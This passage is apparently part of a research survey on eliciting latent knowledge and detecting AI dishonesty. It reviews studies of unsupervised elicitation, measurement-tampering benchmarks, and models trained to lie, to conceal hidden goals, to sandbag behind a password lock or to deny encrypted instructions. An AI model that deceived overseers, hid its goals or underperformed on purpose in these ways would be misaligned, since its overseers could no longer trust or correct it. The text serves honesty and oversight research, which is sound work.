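*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why methods like ICM and debate can improve accuracy. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, and shows that the most coherent answers are those with the shortest description relative to the pretrained model. Preferring short descriptions protects against fitting chance patterns in the data. The paper argues that the pretrained model is the best available standard for measuring description length because it has learned from the largest sample. However, people wrote most of that sample, so a common human mistake may also have a short description.

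### What simpler methods achieve

In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. On Alpaca and GSM8K, they had the model label each example on its own, removed contradictions and trained on what was left. This came close to the accuracy of training on correct labels. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label gave accuracy within one percentage point of showing it several correctly labelled ones. Methods much simpler than a search for mutual predictability can therefore come close to the accuracy of correct labels on these datasets.

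Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. In their run on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then collapsed to about 46 per cent before the search finished. On the blog task, it reached about 65 per cent and fell back to 60. Without correct labels, developers couldn't tell when to stop such a search. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

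On TruthfulQA, they found that the contradiction check may reveal some of the answers. Suppose several replies name different cities as the largest in Europe that is not a capital, and all of them are wrong. The check uses the correct answers to require that these replies all get the same label. The model can then label them all false, either because one is obviously false or because they contradict each other and so are unlikely to all be true. This weakens the one result in the ICM paper that involves popular misconceptions.

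With larger training sets, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 more percentage points. Most of the simple methods either didn't improve or fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect these methods to draw out superhuman knowledge, since the methods may fail when some human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

### Stress tests with competing features

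In a later paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026), several of the same researchers built datasets with that kind of difficulty and tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on them. As a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, they used bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round serve as examples in the next. They also tested training on easy questions with known answers, hoping that what the model learns would carry over to hard ones.

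In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. This opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Differences in style had less effect. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

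Canavan and colleagues ran another test on statements by politicians and other public figures, and they knew each statement's accuracy and political leaning. When they asked the model whether a statement was factually correct, every method except one that combined many PCA probes gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Both tests are relevant to the vault problem because the correct answer often differs from the competing belief or leaning.

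Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods when failures were rare or absent in the training data. They trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe, and then measured how well each method separated safe sequences from malicious ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Every method that learned from the unbalanced data scored 0.75 or less. A probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers instead of these data reached 0.87 on a large Llama model but only 0.67 on a small one. A vault's recordings would be unbalanced in the same way if they included very few thefts.

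A third test mixed mathematics, which has right answers, with political claims about how things ought to be. Ideally, a method would be much less confident about the political claims, but every method without full supervision was about equally confident about both. Such a method might also give a confident answer about whether a theft occurred when the predictor was uncertain.

Combining several probes, or adding some labelled easy questions to CCS, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues are most concerned that developers would not notice such failures, since developers would use these methods exactly where they have no correct labels. They might see good results on a standard benchmark when the method had started to report something else.

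### Consistent forecasts

Researchers can use forecasting to test whether consistent answers tend to be accurate, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its forecast, but everyone can check it later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and scored how far the answers violated the rules of probability.

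Their score measures the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader could sell a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would take in $1.20 and pay out $1 whoever won. If the forecasts were 60 and 40 per cent, there would be no guaranteed profit.

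Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared error of a forecast once the outcome is known. Developers can therefore use consistency as an early sign of quality. But a correlation across forecasters doesn't show that training a forecaster to be consistent would make it more accurate. For example, a model that gave each candidate in every two-way race a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly consistent, but its forecasts wouldn't help predict who would win.

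These experiments also have no judge whose mistaken beliefs a model could imitate, and the outcomes eventually become public. A model could pass all the checks by forecasting what a careful person would expect.

### Test beds with a built-in gap

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the SmartVault story into data for language models. Each example is a text with several measurements meant to show whether something has happened. The measurements can all be positive either because it did happen or because something tampered with them. A model learns to predict the measurements, and developers then have to tell the two cases apart using a trusted set of examples without tampering.

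In this setup, a judge who relied on the measurements would be wrong in every case of successful tampering. The techniques tested did better than simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The models only predicted measurements that the datasets supplied and didn't choose any actions. The paper recommends building better benchmarks and training a system that acts, so that researchers can measure success more directly.

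In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. Linear probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer, even though the model's output was wrong.

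Here Bob represents the mistaken judge. The result is more encouraging than the one with Alice's film reviews, but the most successful probes learned from correct labels in the Alice prompts. For the vault, that corresponds to training a probe on easy cases and hoping that it keeps translating in hard ones. The training data also clearly marked when the models should make errors and included correct answers for all other cases. Training a reporter only on human labels would not create the same pressure to keep correct and mistaken answers separate.

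### Anthropic's comparison of honesty methods

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared a wide range of methods on Claude models that answer falsely in certain situations. They count a statement as a lie if the model that generates it believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The table lists their five settings.

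| Setting | What the model answers falsely about | Cause of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | facts it otherwise gets right | a role in the prompt that rewards lying |
| Harm pressure | multiple-choice questions | signs that the user wants to do harm |
| Password lock | mathematics problems | training to do badly without a password |
| Secret side constraint | an encrypted instruction it is following | training to deny the instruction |
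| Auditing game | its own hidden goal | training to conceal the goal |

Wang and colleagues did not allow any method to use labels from these settings, because developers wouldn't have such labels where honesty matters most. The methods could train on unrelated examples. The main training dataset contained prompts that told the model to deceive people, for instance by playing down dangerous faults in a car. These were followed by questions about the deception, with honest confessions as the answers.

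Without intervention, the models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. Training on the confessions raised this to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65 per cent. Training on unrelated data, such as code or ordinary web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement didn't come just from disrupting a fragile tendency to lie.

The results varied widely between settings. The best combination reached about 80 per cent or more in the MASK, harm-pressure and secret-constraint settings. With the password lock, it recovered 58 per cent of the unlocked model's performance. Progress was smallest in the auditing game, where the model was honest 36 per cent of the time after training on confessions and only 10 per cent of the time with prompting.

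To detect lies, Wang and colleagues showed the model a transcript of its own answer in a separate conversation and asked whether it contained anything false. This simple method averaged an AUROC of 0.82, and the same honesty training and prompting raised it to 0.88. Probes for truth did poorly in early tests, so the researchers stopped working on them. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, scored only 0.54. These negative results are tentative, because the researchers say the methods might do better with more dedicated work.

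The secret side constraint experiment most resembles the vault example. The instruction is encrypted by shifting each letter 19 places along the alphabet. An overseer who can't read the code can't tell whether the model's denial is true, but the model obeys the instruction, so it must be able to read it. The two worlds are therefore equivalent for the observer but not in the evidence. Honesty training on cases people could check carried over to this one.

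Whether this would carry over to a human simulator is less clear. These models gave false answers because of pressure or special training, and they often identified the same answers as false when asked in a different way. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that lies which hold up across many contexts don't easily arise by default, though they made little effort to produce such lies. In the vault example, a human simulator would say that the diamond was safe and, if asked, that this answer was true, because a person watching the video would agree.

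The researchers also couldn't always establish what a model believed. In the password setting, they had the model continue the conversation as a user. This user rejected 77 per cent of wrong solutions, but also 40 per cent of correct ones. They did not test whether their methods would still work if developers used them to reward a model during training.

### Asking for a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments with its method of describing the evaluator in each training prompt. In the first, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the point of view in each prompt. They then asked the model for "unbiased" answers, a label that never appeared in training.

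An automated judge rated 64.8 per cent of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0 per cent, although it also refused to answer more often. The method therefore undid part of the harm from biased data but didn't improve on the original model. The experiment also involves no hidden facts, since even-handedness depends on how an answer treats two sides.

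The second experiment does separate the truth from the evaluator's verdict. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and asked it whether the answer was correct. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, on a scale s. When the user was wrong, saying so earned a basic reward of 1, and agreeing with the user earned s. The researchers trained the model with values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, then tested it with a label of 0 per cent, meaning that the evaluator couldn't be swayed.

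Without labels, the trained model accepted 47.9 per cent of wrong answers, about the same as before training. With correct labels, it accepted 21.6 per cent on average, and its accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. But results varied widely between runs, as the model learned to follow the label in six of nine runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three.

The reward explains part of this success. Agreement earns a higher reward than honesty only when s is above 1. When s is between 0.5 and 1, training already rewards the model for correcting the user, so a request for an even stricter evaluator extends a pattern in the data. If the values of s were spread evenly, agreement and honesty would earn the same average reward, which may be why training without labels changed so little.

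One-digit addition can't show how the method would handle a theft that no available evaluator catches, because both the model and the people who set the rewards know every answer.
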